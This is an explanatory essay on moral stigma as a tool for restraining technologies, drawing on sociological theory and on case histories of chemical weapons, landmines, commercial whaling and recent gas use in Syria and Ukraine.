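# Moral stigma as a tool of technology governance and its record

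## What moral stigma is and how to tell whether it works

Moral stigma is disapproval that marks an activity and those who take part in it as shameful, so that people lose standing by associating with it. Campaigners have long used it to restrain technologies. Opponents of chemical weapons and landmines tried to make the weapons disgraceful as well as illegal, and anti-smoking groups tried to do the same to tobacco companies and their advertising. Some scientists have directed similar disapproval at gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger properties. The dispute concerns experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. Some people who fear advanced AI want its developers to be stigmatized too. In each case, campaigners hope that governments, firms or researchers will forgo something useful or profitable because of how others would regard them.

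### The concept

The word "stigma" comes from the signs that ancient Greeks cut or burned into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors to warn others away. The sociologist Erving Goffman gave it its modern sense in *Stigma* (1963), as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" and reduces its bearer in other people's minds from a whole person to a tainted one. The same attribute can discredit one person and be ordinary in another, so he treated stigma as a relationship between an attribute and what people expect. In some American jobs, he observed, people without a college education hid the fact, while in others the few graduates hid their degrees. By the same reasoning, no chemical or machine is shameful in itself. Work on nerve agents might ruin a university chemist's reputation but be a normal posting for a military chemist.

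Expectations of this sort are norms, shared ideas about how people, firms or states ought to behave. A taboo is a norm so strong that hardly anyone discusses breaking it as an option, whatever the advantage. Stigma falls on those who break a norm or seem to.

The sociology paper *Conceptualizing Stigma* (Link and Phelan, 2001) breaks stigma into parts. People pick out a difference and label it. They connect the label to a stereotype, a set of bad qualities they assume everyone with the label has. They separate "them" from "us", and the labeled people lose status and suffer discrimination. Under this definition, it is stigma only when all of this happens together and the people doing the labeling have enough power for it to have consequences.

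A 1987 experiment by Link and colleagues illustrates how a label leads people to apply their beliefs about a group to an individual. Respondents read a description of a person, and a random half of the descriptions called that person a former mental patient while the other half said a former back-pain patient. The researchers also asked respondents how dangerous they thought mental patients were in general. That belief strongly predicted whether respondents rejected the "former mental patient" but was unrelated to how they treated the "former back-pain patient".

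Link and Phelan's definition of stigma also requires power. They imagine psychiatric patients who call certain staff "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, avoid them and joke about them. Every other component of stigma is present, but the staff are not a stigmatized group, because the patients lack the power to give their disapproval any consequences. Link and Phelan therefore ask whether would-be stigmatizers can get their label widely recognized, get the culture to accept the stereotype, maintain the separation, and control access to things like jobs, housing and education. Campaigners against a technology usually lack that control, so they have to persuade universities, banks, employers and governments, which have it, to act on the disapproval.

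Link and Phelan also treat stigma as a matter of degree, since a label can be more or less prominent and the loss of status larger or smaller. In the weakest cases, a label has few further effects. The political scientist Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, gives the example of the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt people believe them to be. The index labels countries and affects how donors allocate aid, but in her view full stigmatization also requires status loss and discrimination.

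Most of this theory comes from the study of people whom stigma wrongs, such as psychiatric patients and ethnic minorities, and its developers mostly want to reduce stigma. Campaigners apply the same mechanism to ministries and corporations, which are far better able to fight back than the people in the original studies. Stigma can still wrong people if it falls on individuals with little say over the activity.

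### Law, sanctions and factual criticism

Stigma often accompanies law, economic sanctions and ordinary criticism, but it is distinct from them. A law creates a duty that a court can enforce with a penalty of known size, whereas stigma has no court, appeal or fixed term. It can outlast a legal penalty and extend to people who did nothing wrong. Goffman reprinted a letter to a newspaper advice column from a twelve-year-old girl whose father was an ex-convict. He had served his sentence, but her schoolmates' mothers still kept their children away from her.

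Economic sanctions work through material loss that a government imposes by decree. They can hurt a country whose conduct most of the world considers unremarkable, and they end when the government lifts them. Stigma does harm through the separate decisions of many people who would prefer not to be associated with something. A government may also impose sanctions partly to express disgust, and a target that gives way may then be responding to the material loss or to the stigma.

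Factual criticism is the hardest to separate from stigma. If a critic says that a pesticide harms bees, or that a laboratory has had three accidents, the other side can dispute the claim with evidence or fix the problem. Devers, Dewett and colleagues, in *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma*, draw a related line between a firm's reputation and its stigma. A reputation is an assessment of one particular firm that signals its quality and likely behavior, while stigma places the firm in a bad category and defines it by that category. On their account, stigma also requires an emotional reaction such as disgust or fear, which a poor reputation does not. Pollock, Lashley and colleagues, in *Which of these things are not like the others*, likewise compare such judgments by their rational, emotional and moral sides. In practice, facts supply much of the material for stigma. A campaign may move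 from "this product is dangerous" to "decent people don't work there" within a single leaflet, and making the product safer would answer only the first charge.

### Activities, firms and people

Disapproval can attach to an activity, such as testing a weapon, to a firm that carries it out, or to a person who works for the firm, and it moves between them quite easily. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Stigma beyond levels*, reviewed 239 articles and found that researchers had studied the stigma of individuals, occupations, organizations and industries in near isolation from one another, although stigma passes between them.

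Targets of stigma differ greatly in what they can do about it. Devers and colleagues point out that a firm can redraw its own boundaries. When lending to risky home buyers became disreputable in 2007, Lehman Brothers and Capital One closed the units that did it. A firm can also dilute the stigma, as the arms manufacturers in Zhang and colleagues' review did by also operating in civil aviation. And a firm may be disgraced only among some audiences. In the 2000s, labor activists called Wal-Mart evil while many customers and financial analysts praised it.

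A person has fewer ways to escape stigma. Someone can leave a job, but Goffman noticed that people who correct a blemish are often seen afterward as people who once had it, rather than as normal. Campaigners therefore have a practical reason to target the activity rather than the person. Shame about an activity ends when the activity stops, which gives people an incentive to stop. Much of that incentive is lost if the shame stays with them whatever they do next.

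### Four routes to changed conduct

Suppose that a campaign does make a technology shameful. There are roughly four ways in which that could alter what anyone does.

Stigma can work by lowering a state's standing among other states. Governments generally want others to treat them as respectable members of international society, and a government that others call a pariah loses some of that respect. Adler-Nissen judges that international shaming was arguably effective against South Africa in the 1990s, while against Iran it may merely have helped to entrench the regime. She stresses that states can choose to accept the stigma and reform, reject it, or treat it as a badge of honor, as she argues Cuba did.

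Stigma can also work through money and customers. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury compared the movement to sell shares in oil, gas and coal companies with earlier campaigns against tobacco, apartheid South Africa, armaments, gambling and pornography, in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*. According to AlterNet (2013), they concluded that such campaigns had little direct effect on share prices or the ability to raise funds, but that damage to reputation could still have major financial consequences. Eco-Business' account of the study, *Bubble may burst for fossil fuel giants*, gave the example that banks might hesitate to lend to a coal company. Those who go on investing may demand an extra return, called a stigma premium.

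Stigma can also reduce the supply of workers. CleanTechnica (2013) reported that the Oxford researchers listed potential employees among those a bad image scares away. Goffman's work suggests why stigma might deter more people than those who personally object to the work. Disgrace spreads to people close to the stigmatized person, such as the hangman's family, though more weakly at each step. Anyone considering the hangman's job therefore has to think about what his wife and children will hear. However, Zhang and colleagues report many studies of people in "dirty work", jobs that others look down on, who find positive meaning in the job, focus on its cleaner parts or form close communities with colleagues. These responses can help a stigmatized trade keep recruiting for a long time.

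The last route is through lawmakers' willingness to regulate. According to the Oxford account, politicians prefer to deal with "clean" firms because a tainted one might cost them their reputation or their re-election. A University of Cambridge report on divestment describes the proponents' argument that stigma offsets the political and financial power of fossil fuel companies and so creates the conditions for political change, as well as the objection that divestment is a hollow gesture. The campaign against apartheid is a fair example of this route. After years of campus protest over investments in South Africa, the US Congress imposed sanctions in 1986 over President Reagan's veto.

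These routes can substitute for one another. Link and Phelan argue that nobody can measure a stigma from one outcome, because it affects many at once. A study of share prices alone could find no effect while a company was losing recruits and allies in parliament.

### Why success is hard to prove

Ben Caldecott, one of the Oxford researchers, said that in every case they reviewed, divestment campaigns "were successful in lobbying for restrictive legislation". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the cases were all well-known campaigns, and those that died out early are less likely to be included in such a comparison. It also doesn't show how much the campaigns contributed to the laws.

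The effect of stigma is hard to isolate because other pressures usually accompany it. In the years before apartheid ended, South Africa faced trade sanctions, revolt at home and the end of the Cold War, as well as shame. One study that Zhang and colleagues reviewed examines firms that abandoned their nuclear power units to dissociate themselves from the stigma of nuclear energy. But building reactors in the United States had also become slow and expensive, and the rules had tightened after accidents. Stigma may have helped to bring about the tighter rules, or the accidents may have caused both the rules and the stigma. The effects of lawsuits and of a technology's declining usefulness are also hard to separate from those of stigma, since a weapon is easier to condemn when generals no longer want it.

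A ban or campaign can also appear to work because of a selection effect, in which it gets credit for restraint by those who would have held back anyway. Suppose that, of 100 states, 60 have no use for a certain weapon and 40 use it. A treaty against the weapon opens, and 54 of the 60 join, along with 6 of the 40, but joining changes nobody's behavior. Then 10 percent of members use the weapon (6 of 60), compared with 85 percent of non-members (34 of 40). The treaty seems to have cut use by 75 percentage points, but its real effect is zero. Researchers can reduce this error by accounting for what each state was doing before it joined. *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms*, in Peace Science Digest, summarizes a study of the landmine ban in which the apparent effect of signing on governments disappeared after this correction. The correction is imperfect, since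 a government may join just when it has decided, for its own reasons, to give the weapon up.

Secrecy biases the count in the same direction. Goffman distinguished the discredited, whose mark others already know about, from the discreditable, who can still hide it and so have a strong reason to. Zhang and colleagues' review describes Ontario wineries that hid having once made wine from a grape that connoisseurs despise. The motive to hide a weapons program is much stronger. A successful stigma increases the pressure to conceal, so visible activity may fall faster than actual activity, and an observer who counts only visible activity will overrate the campaign.

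It is also possible to underestimate the effect of stigma. When shame works best, someone drops a project before it begins, which leaves little record. Historians have much more material on weapons that armies used than on those a minister quickly rejected. A lack of proof that stigma worked therefore does not prove that it failed, though it cannot by itself support any particular claim of success.

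### Four questions for each case

Given these problems, no single test will do. Four questions, put to every case in the same form, deal with most of them.

1. Did conduct change, or only speech?
2. Did the change come before any legal duty?
3. Did it reach actors who were not bound?
4. Did it last once the activity became valuable again?

Speech is the easiest thing for a campaign to change. Bergman and Foxon, in *Impacts of the fossil fuel divestment movement*, found from interviews that even critics of divestment accept that it changed public discourse. They also credit it with strong indirect effects on the financial world. Neither is yet a change in coal production. For a weapon, the conduct that counts is use, production and stockpiling, and for a line of research it is the experiments that people fund and carry out. Changes in speech still matter because they may be an early stage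 of changes in conduct, and an actor who now denies what it once boasted of has at least acknowledged the norm.

The question about timing helps separate shame from fear of punishment. If firms stop before the law requires it, the law didn't force them, but they may have expected it to. Ansar and colleagues thought that campaigners could hurt fossil fuel companies merely by making investors expect a carbon tax. Early change is therefore better evidence of stigma where no legislation was expected.

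Actors outside the rules offer the best check on the selection effect. A non-party to a treaty banning a weapon is a state that has not joined the treaty, so it is not legally bound and has not promised to comply. If it still holds back from using the weapon, the treaty's legal force cannot be the reason. The state must also have the means to use the weapon and some occasion to do so, since abstention by a country with no army proves nothing. In other cases, companies in countries without the relevant law, or privately funded laboratories not covered by a public funder's rules, can provide the same check.

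Durability is the most demanding of the four, because it rules out the explanation that the technology had lost its appeal. It also identifies stigmas that fade, such as the shame once attached to corporate bankruptcy in the United States, which Devers and colleagues note had virtually disappeared by the time they wrote. The periods to examine most closely are those when a war, a shortage or a rival's progress gave someone a new reason to return to the technology.

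## How campaigners made chemical weapons and landmines shameful

Armies used both poison gas and landmines in large quantities, and many officers thought them useful. Most governments would now be embarrassed to defend either. The political scientist Richard Price wrote influential accounts of how each weapon became stigmatized, and five steps stand out across the two histories. People define a clear category, so that anyone can tell whether a weapon belongs to it. They show the victims. They tie the weapon to something already condemned, which Price calls grafting. They shift the burden of proof from those who want a ban to those who want to use the weapon. Finally, they put the prohibition into law, which gives later governments something to build on. The steps need not come in that order. With gas, the law came first, sixteen years before the first large attack.

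### Gas: a ban before the weapon existed

In 1899 Russia, which feared the effect of industry on armaments, called a peace conference in The Hague. Delegates agreed not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". No army had such a shell. In BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*, a radio interview, Price called the ban "almost a throwaway", since delegates thought they were giving up nothing. New weapons, from the crossbow to the submarine, usually provoke outrage until armies get used to them, but diplomats condemned gas before that could happen.

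The United States refused to join the ban. *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (Price 1995) quotes a member of the American commission who noticed "a certain disposition" to "attach odium" to the American view. So the government was already losing some standing for refusing to give up a weapon that nobody had.

The same conference banned poison and poisoned weapons with little discussion. That prohibition was much older, and *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons* notes that it also appeared in the Brussels declaration of 1874, which never came into force. Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, argues that the norm against chemical weapons builds on this taboo. Military manuals treated poisoning as a crime rather than soldiering because it relies on treachery and is done unseen. The link between the two norms probably formed gradually. Delegates in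 1899 wrote separate rules for poison and for gas shells, which suggests that they did not regard gas as just another poison. Later treaties joined the two by banning "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases".

*The World's Red Line* (Price 2013) finds it too easy to attribute the stigma against chemical weapons to an inborn horror of poison rather than to campaigners. Wilfred Owen's poem "Dulce et Decorum Est" made a gas attack unforgettable, but the soldiers in *All Quiet on the Western Front* feared tanks more. If the revulsion were inborn, people who had been through gas attacks should have been the least likely to defend gas, but some veterans did. The strategist B.H. Liddell Hart, who was himself gassed, later recommended it as more humane than conventional weapons. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organization, called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare".

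The Hague rule failed its first test in April 1915, when German troops released chlorine from cylinders in their trenches instead of firing it in shells. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* explains that this got around the wording. The delegates had banned only one way of delivering gas. The British press reported the attack as an atrocity, and the Germans replied that gas was no crueler than blowing soldiers to bits with howitzers. Price observes that critics of gas rarely compared it with high explosives, then or later, while its defenders regularly did. By making the comparison, the defenders accepted that gas needed a defense, so the burden of proof had begun to shift to them.

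The ban also had some effect on conduct for a while. The French and British at first forbade shells filled with phosgene or prussic acid, two highly toxic agents. The French permitted phosgene only when Verdun seemed in danger in February 1916, and first fired prussic acid on the Somme that July. After the war, the director of the French chemical services claimed that France had held back its phosgene shells until Germany used something comparable, though he had an obvious motive to say so. At best, the rule delayed escalation by some months. Gas attacks had become daily by 1918, according to The Trench, a website on the history of chemical weapons.

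Fear for civilians turned a broken rule into a strong stigma, and much of that fear came from people who wanted more gas. Chemical companies in the United States and Britain were seeking tariffs, the armies' gas departments were trying to survive peacetime budgets, and both spread frightening claims about the next war. In March 1921 *The New York Times*, relying on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, ran a headline about a poison that would kill anyone touched by three drops. Opponents of gas were telling the same stories, so nobody contradicted them. Few civilians had been gassed during the war, and Price thinks this made the fear stronger, because people never got used to gas as they later did to bombing. By 1926 the lobby had seen its mistake, and the president of the American Chemical Society blamed the public's feeling about gas on hysteria and propaganda.

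This fear put gas back on the diplomatic agenda. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like high explosives and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of noncombatants. But the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use, although American officials recognized that the United States would lose a military advantage. This is some evidence against the common view that governments only ban weapons they have no use for. The treaty article described gas as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world". Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, explain that delegates accepted the article because it seemed neither new nor very important. It repeated the Hague declaration and the Versailles treaty's ban on German gas, and it left every country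 free to prepare for chemical war.

The Washington treaty never came into force, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of gas in war. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed to any of this without the declaration of 1899. Nobody can test that claim, but the texts do cite one another. Each group of diplomats could believe it was only restating an existing rule, even though the war had just shown that armies would break it.

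The protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and most governments joined on condition that it would no longer bind them toward any power that broke it. The US Senate declined to ratify it, and the United States did not join until 1975. During the Senate debate, David Reed objected that the ban would stop Americans from using gas "against the next savage race" and force them to use bayonets and shrapnel instead. But people now judged gas differently from other weapons, which caused outrage when armies used them in certain ways, such as against civilians or the wounded. Any use of gas was controversial, even against enemy soldiers.

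Reed's phrase also points to an ugly side of the stigma. The Hague declaration bound its parties only in wars with one another, and the diplomats who wrote such rules thought of themselves as a society of civilized states, so they considered it barbarous to use gas against another member. Price argues that this made it harder for the industrial powers to use gas against one another but weakened the taboo elsewhere, as Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 suggests.

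### Landmines: a ban on a weapon in everyday use

The campaign against landmines had no such head start, because armies had laid antipersonnel mines for decades and regarded them as ordinary equipment. When the Cold War ended, attention shifted from a possible clash of superpowers to the smaller wars in which these mines were killing people. *Do Wishes Matter* (Varda and Popadić, 2025) cites estimates that mines killed or injured as many as 300 people each week, mostly civilians. In 1992 six humanitarian and human rights organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Its members included groups that cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs and so knew the injuries firsthand.

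Campaigners could show the victims of landmines more easily than those of gas, whom people had to imagine. Survivors who had lost legs attended the negotiations and spoke to delegates. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in front of international media. Mines suited this approach because they stay in the ground after a war, when the person who steps on one is often a farmer or a child and no military purpose remains to excuse the injury.

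The campaign also chose its category well, asking for a ban on all antipersonnel mines but leaving antitank mines alone. The eventual treaty defines the banned weapon as a mine set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. This covers "smart" mines, which destroy or disarm themselves after a set time and which the United States wanted to keep. Exempting them might have been defensible on humanitarian grounds, since they leave less danger behind, but it would have turned the simple question of whether a country uses antipersonnel mines into a technical one about failure rates that the public couldn't follow.

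Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) uses the landmine campaign to show how private groups can teach states what their own security interests are. Grafting, or tying a new norm to accepted ones, is central to his account. The laws of war already forbade attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Campaigners argued that mines violated both rules, so a government that accepted them seemed bound to accept a ban. They also called mines "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion", which gave mines some of the stigma attached to gas.

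Campaigners then pressed governments to explain in public why they needed mines, something military planners had seldom had to do for outsiders. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, argues that campaigners moved such decisions from military commanders and arms control diplomats into open debate by using the military's own legal principles against its practices. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of past wars that found the military value of mines to be limited and far outweighed by the harm. After that, defense ministries could no longer simply state that mines were useful and had to show that their value justified the harm. Timing also helped, because armies in the early 1990s were already rethinking what they needed. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, lists high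 policy uncertainty among the conditions for such campaigns to succeed, along with the chance to reframe an issue, money and strategic partners.

Getting a ban into law was the hardest step. Governments were already discussing mines at review meetings for a UN convention on conventional weapons, held in Vienna and Geneva in 1995 and 1996. Those talks worked by consensus, so any one government could block a ban. They tightened restrictions on mines, but campaigners thought the new rules far too weak. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban, in effect bypassing the UN talks. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, failed to get them and stayed out. In December, 122 states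 signed the treaty.

By leaving the consensus talks, the campaign got a treaty without exceptions, which preserved the clear category that made the stigma possible, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out. Varda and Popadić argue that states refuse such norms when they think their national security is at stake. They propose limiting the ban to "dumb" mines so that the great powers might join. That could bring in more of the armies that matter most, but it would reopen the question of which mines are acceptable.

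### Praise as well as shame

Varda and Popadić, following the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink, describe the rush to sign the landmine ban as a "norm cascade". Once about 60 states supported the ban, including major producers such as France and Britain, about 60 more joined within months. The usual explanation is that latecomers copy their peers and want to avoid criticism.

Petrova's *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (2019) finds that shaming laggards mattered less early on. It studies the mine treaty and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. In both cases, Petrova finds, states moved early because they aspired to lead, and campaigners encouraged them with praise. She also argues that the opposition of the great powers helped the new norms take off. Her finding helps explain the Ottawa process. Middle-sized countries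 rarely get to lead the world on a question of weapons, and Canada could do so partly because the United States was not in charge.

Praise and shame are probably less separate than they sound. Each government that campaigners praised for giving up mines made the remaining users look more isolated, so praise helped to create the respectable majority that shame requires. But praise attracts governments that can easily give up the weapon, so counting their restraint as the treaty's success would introduce a selection effect.

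### Commercial whaling: a stigma that did not fully take

The campaign against commercial whaling had public sympathy in most Western countries and won its legal ban, but several countries never accepted that whaling was shameful. Governments created the International Whaling Commission after the Second World War to manage whale hunting, which they assumed would continue. Activist groups began an intense campaign in the early 1970s, and in 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. Sakaguchi (2013), in *The roles of activist NGOs in the development and transformation of IWC regime*, reports that six whaling countries then stopped under threat of US sanctions, while Japan, Norway and Iceland held out. Even where the moratorium worked, fear of economic loss may explain its success better than shame does.

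Bailey (2008) gives several reasons why the anti-whaling norm never took hold. It was ambiguous, no body of experts formed to support it, and it conflicted with other powerful norms. The leading anti-whaling states lost prestige relative to the whaling states. The activists' tactics also failed to win over the public in the main whaling countries and produced what she calls a counter-boomerang effect, in which the pressure came back against those who applied it.

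The first step to fail was defining the category. The moratorium did not settle whether commercial whaling was wrong because whales were scarce or because nobody should kill them. While stocks were low, both views led to the same policy. EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban* recounts that in 1992 the commission's scientists suggested that minke whales in the Antarctic and North Atlantic were numerous enough to allow some hunting. The commission refused, Iceland withdrew, and Norway resumed commercial hunting. Whalers could now say that they had met the burden of proof and that their opponents had changed their grounds for objecting. Exceptions for scientific research and subsistence hunting blurred the category further, because Japan could keep catching whales in the name of research.

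The campaign had also failed to persuade people in whaling countries to see whales as victims. Sakaguchi finds that activists did not invest in persuading the public there and pushed for the moratorium instead. He considers the campaign a qualified success at best. Putting the law before public persuasion had worked for gas, but the delegates in 1899 were giving up a weapon that none of them had. The moratorium required Norwegian and Japanese whalers to give up their living, and their governments had to defend it to voters who saw nothing wrong with the hunt.

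## Chemical weapons: restraint, denial and violation

In the century since the Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of gas in war, most armies have avoided it most of the time. When they did use it, they nearly always chose enemies who could not retaliate in kind, so it is hard to credit stigma with the restraint.

### The record

Italy had already joined the Geneva Protocol when its aircraft sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in 1935–36. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas repeatedly in China from the late 1930s. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. A few years later, Italy and Japan used almost no gas against Britain and the United States, which had large stocks of their own.

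Germany, Britain and the United States also built up large stocks of chemical weapons but did not use them in battle. The German government murdered millions of people with gas in its camps, so a moral objection to gassing people does not explain its army's restraint.

From 1983 Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in a chemical attack on Halabja. Price notes that governments largely ignored these attacks, continuing an older habit of quietly tolerating the use of gas outside the "civilized" world.

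He also credits the attacks with prompting the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. Unlike the Geneva Protocol, the convention bans development, production and possession as well as use, and it allows no exception for retaliation. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them, supervised by inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks, which had totalled more than 72,000 tonnes worldwide.

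That is an expensive change in conduct. But the two countries with the largest stocks, the United States and Russia, also had nuclear weapons, and states tend to lose interest in chemical weapons once they have nuclear ones. The total also includes only what governments chose to declare. The convention has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it, too few to show how non-parties behave.

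### Why the armies of the Second World War held back

Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports that Hermann Ochsner, a general who had led Germany's chemical troops, gave it as Hitler's main reason. Germany had secretly developed tabun and sarin, nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, but Hitler's advisers thought the Allies probably had them too. Japan's conduct also fits, since its army gassed Chinese troops, who could not retaliate in kind, but held back against American troops, who could.

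Fear of retaliation explains less of the restraint late in the war. In 1945 American troops were fighting Japanese soldiers dug into caves on Iwo Jima and Okinawa, where gas might have saved many American lives and Japan could have done little in return. The United States had not ratified the protocol, and Japan's gas attacks in China offered an excuse, but the Americans did not use gas. This is close to a test of whether stigma restrains a state that is not bound by treaty. President Roosevelt had ruled out first use in 1943, calling gas outlawed by "the general opinion of civilized mankind", almost the wording of the failed Washington treaty of 1922.

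Ordinary soldiers had fewer objections to chemical weapons. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyzes a 1944 survey of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii, in which up to 91 percent supported using chemical weapons against Japan. Of all respondents, 24 percent favored using them first and 67 percent only in retaliation. Soldiers who had experienced tear gas in training were less willing to use them. Most respondents accepted the Geneva Protocol's version of the norm, but pressure from enlisted soldiers is very unlikely to have kept the United States from using gas against Japan.

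Gas was not yet taboo in London in July 1944, if a taboo is a norm that hardly anyone discusses breaking. With German flying bombs falling on the city, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to calculate coldly whether using gas would benefit Britain, and called it absurd to consider morality. They advised that gas would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* quotes the historian Ulf Schmidt, who argues that scholars have not fully acknowledged how close the Allies came to a full-scale chemical attack.

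Armies were also poorly prepared to use gas. It contaminates ground that an advancing army needs to cross and forces that army to carry masks, protective clothing and decontamination equipment. The German army depended on horses, which were hard to protect. Early in the war, no country had enough gas and equipment to gain much by using gas first.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro tried to explain this lack of preparation in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995). He compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, which governments had also condemned between the wars. Each side could retaliate in all three, but only the restraint on gas lasted. Legro attributes the difference to military culture, the beliefs about how to fight that a service teaches its officers. Britain's air force had built its identity around long-range bombing and Germany's submarine command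 around sinking merchant ships, so both pressed to escalate. No major army thought of gas as its way of fighting, so officers neglected it in peacetime and had little wish to use it in war.

His comparison is a problem for both simpler explanations. Mutual fear should have protected cities as well as trenches, and the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning was about as clear as the rule against gas. But it does not settle why officers disliked gas. Stigma may have had its effect in the 1920s, when public revulsion threatened the survival of the armies' gas departments. A weapon without money or prestige attracts few ambitious officers, and by 1940 generals had not learned to rely on gas. Many officers had also found it unreliable and cumbersome in the First World War, though, so it is hard to tell how much of their distaste was practical.

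### Syria: did a violation strengthen the taboo?

On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. The US government estimated that they killed more than 1,400 people. A year earlier, President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" for the United States. After the attack he prepared air strikes, but Britain's parliament voted against taking part and Congress looked likely to refuse. In September, Russia and the United States agreed that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its arsenal. By June 2014, ships had carried about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of the country.

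Price argued soon afterward that the attack was reinforcing the taboo. He drew on a 1986 argument by the political scientists Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie that a norm can remain valid when someone breaks it, depending on how the violator justifies the act and how others respond. Both sides in Syria denied using gas, governments and the press reacted with far more outrage than they had to Iraq's attacks in the 1980s, and Syria had to join the convention. Price also did not see many other governments waiting to follow Syria's example, and he contrasted this with the damage he thought the Bush administration had done to the norm against torture.

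Some critics asked why 1,400 deaths by gas should matter more than roughly 100,000 deaths by other means. Price doesn't think that gas is necessarily a more horrible way to die. He replied that the gas attack had prompted meaningful action by other countries when the 100,000 deaths had not, so the taboo achieved something that nothing else did. He admitted that the stigma makes other weapons look "conventional" by comparison, but he saw no evidence that governments would have done more about the shelling if they had cared less about the sarin.

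Denial is central to Price's argument, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. A government that denies using gas accepts that using it would be shameful or bring punishment. In the 1920s, by contrast, veterans and senators openly defended gas as humane. A government also can't easily train its whole army with a weapon it claims not to use, or publicly threaten enemies with it. But Bashar al-Assad, as Syria's president, also denied that his forces dropped barrel bombs, crude explosives that had not been singled out by a century of special treaties. A denial may therefore reflect only a government's general wish to avoid blame for killing civilians in war.

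Assad's government lost some standing but went on using gas where it was useful. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, had counted 336 chemical attacks in Syria by early 2019, about nine in ten of them after Ghouta. Most involved chlorine, a common industrial chemical that Syria did not have to give up, but in April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airfield in response. OPCW investigators later attributed several attacks to Syria's air force, and in 2021 the organization's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

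Bentley (2016) makes a more basic objection in *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo*, arguing that politicians exploited the taboo to serve their own interests and that applying it to Syria made the crisis worse. The events can be read this way. Obama's red line let him sound firm while promising to act only in an unusual case, and the disarmament deal let him avoid a war he didn't want. Russia used the deal to protect an ally. Western governments had told Assad to step down, but then needed his cooperation for the inspections. Singling out gas also created what Bentley calls a false hierarchy of weapons, in which shells and barrel bombs could seem more tolerable even though they killed far more people.

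The evidence for exploitation is strong, but it does not contradict Price, because politicians can only exploit a taboo that other people care about. It is harder to establish that the taboo made the war worse. That claim requires some reason to think governments would have done more to stop the conventional killing without the taboo, and the two years before Ghouta suggest otherwise. In a reply to Price, the political scientist Charli Carpenter worried that the reaction to gas had made conventional atrocities easier, but agreed that researchers had to examine this rather than assume it. Price's forecast about imitators has held up only in part. No state has openly returned to chemical warfare, but several have faced accusations of using gas, including a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

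### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

Some years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, an E-International Relations article raised the concern that states would ignore awkward cases, such as riot-control agents and incapacitating chemicals, to keep the main taboo simple, and that these exceptions would gradually erode it. Governments keep riot-control agents such as tear gas for their police, and some have developed stronger incapacitating chemicals. In 2002 Russian forces pumped one of these stronger chemicals into a Moscow theater to end a siege, and at least 125 hostages died. The convention allows members to use riot-control agents for domestic law enforcement but not as a method of warfare.

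The OPCW has confirmed CS, the standard tear gas, several times in Ukraine. In November 2024 it reported that laboratories had detected CS in a grenade and soil collected from the front line in the Dnipropetrovsk region, based on its first visit. A second report, in February 2025, covered three incidents from October 2024, and laboratories found CS in all three (Rozei, 2025, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*). The OPCW published a third report in June 2025.

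None of these reports named a culprit, because Ukraine had requested technical visits, whose mandate did not include finding out where the grenades came from. The treaty provides stronger procedures, including on-site challenge inspections. But *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, published by the London defense institute RUSI, explains that such an inspection along the front would require a ceasefire and the cooperation of both armies. It also considers a strong collective response unlikely because of the politics.

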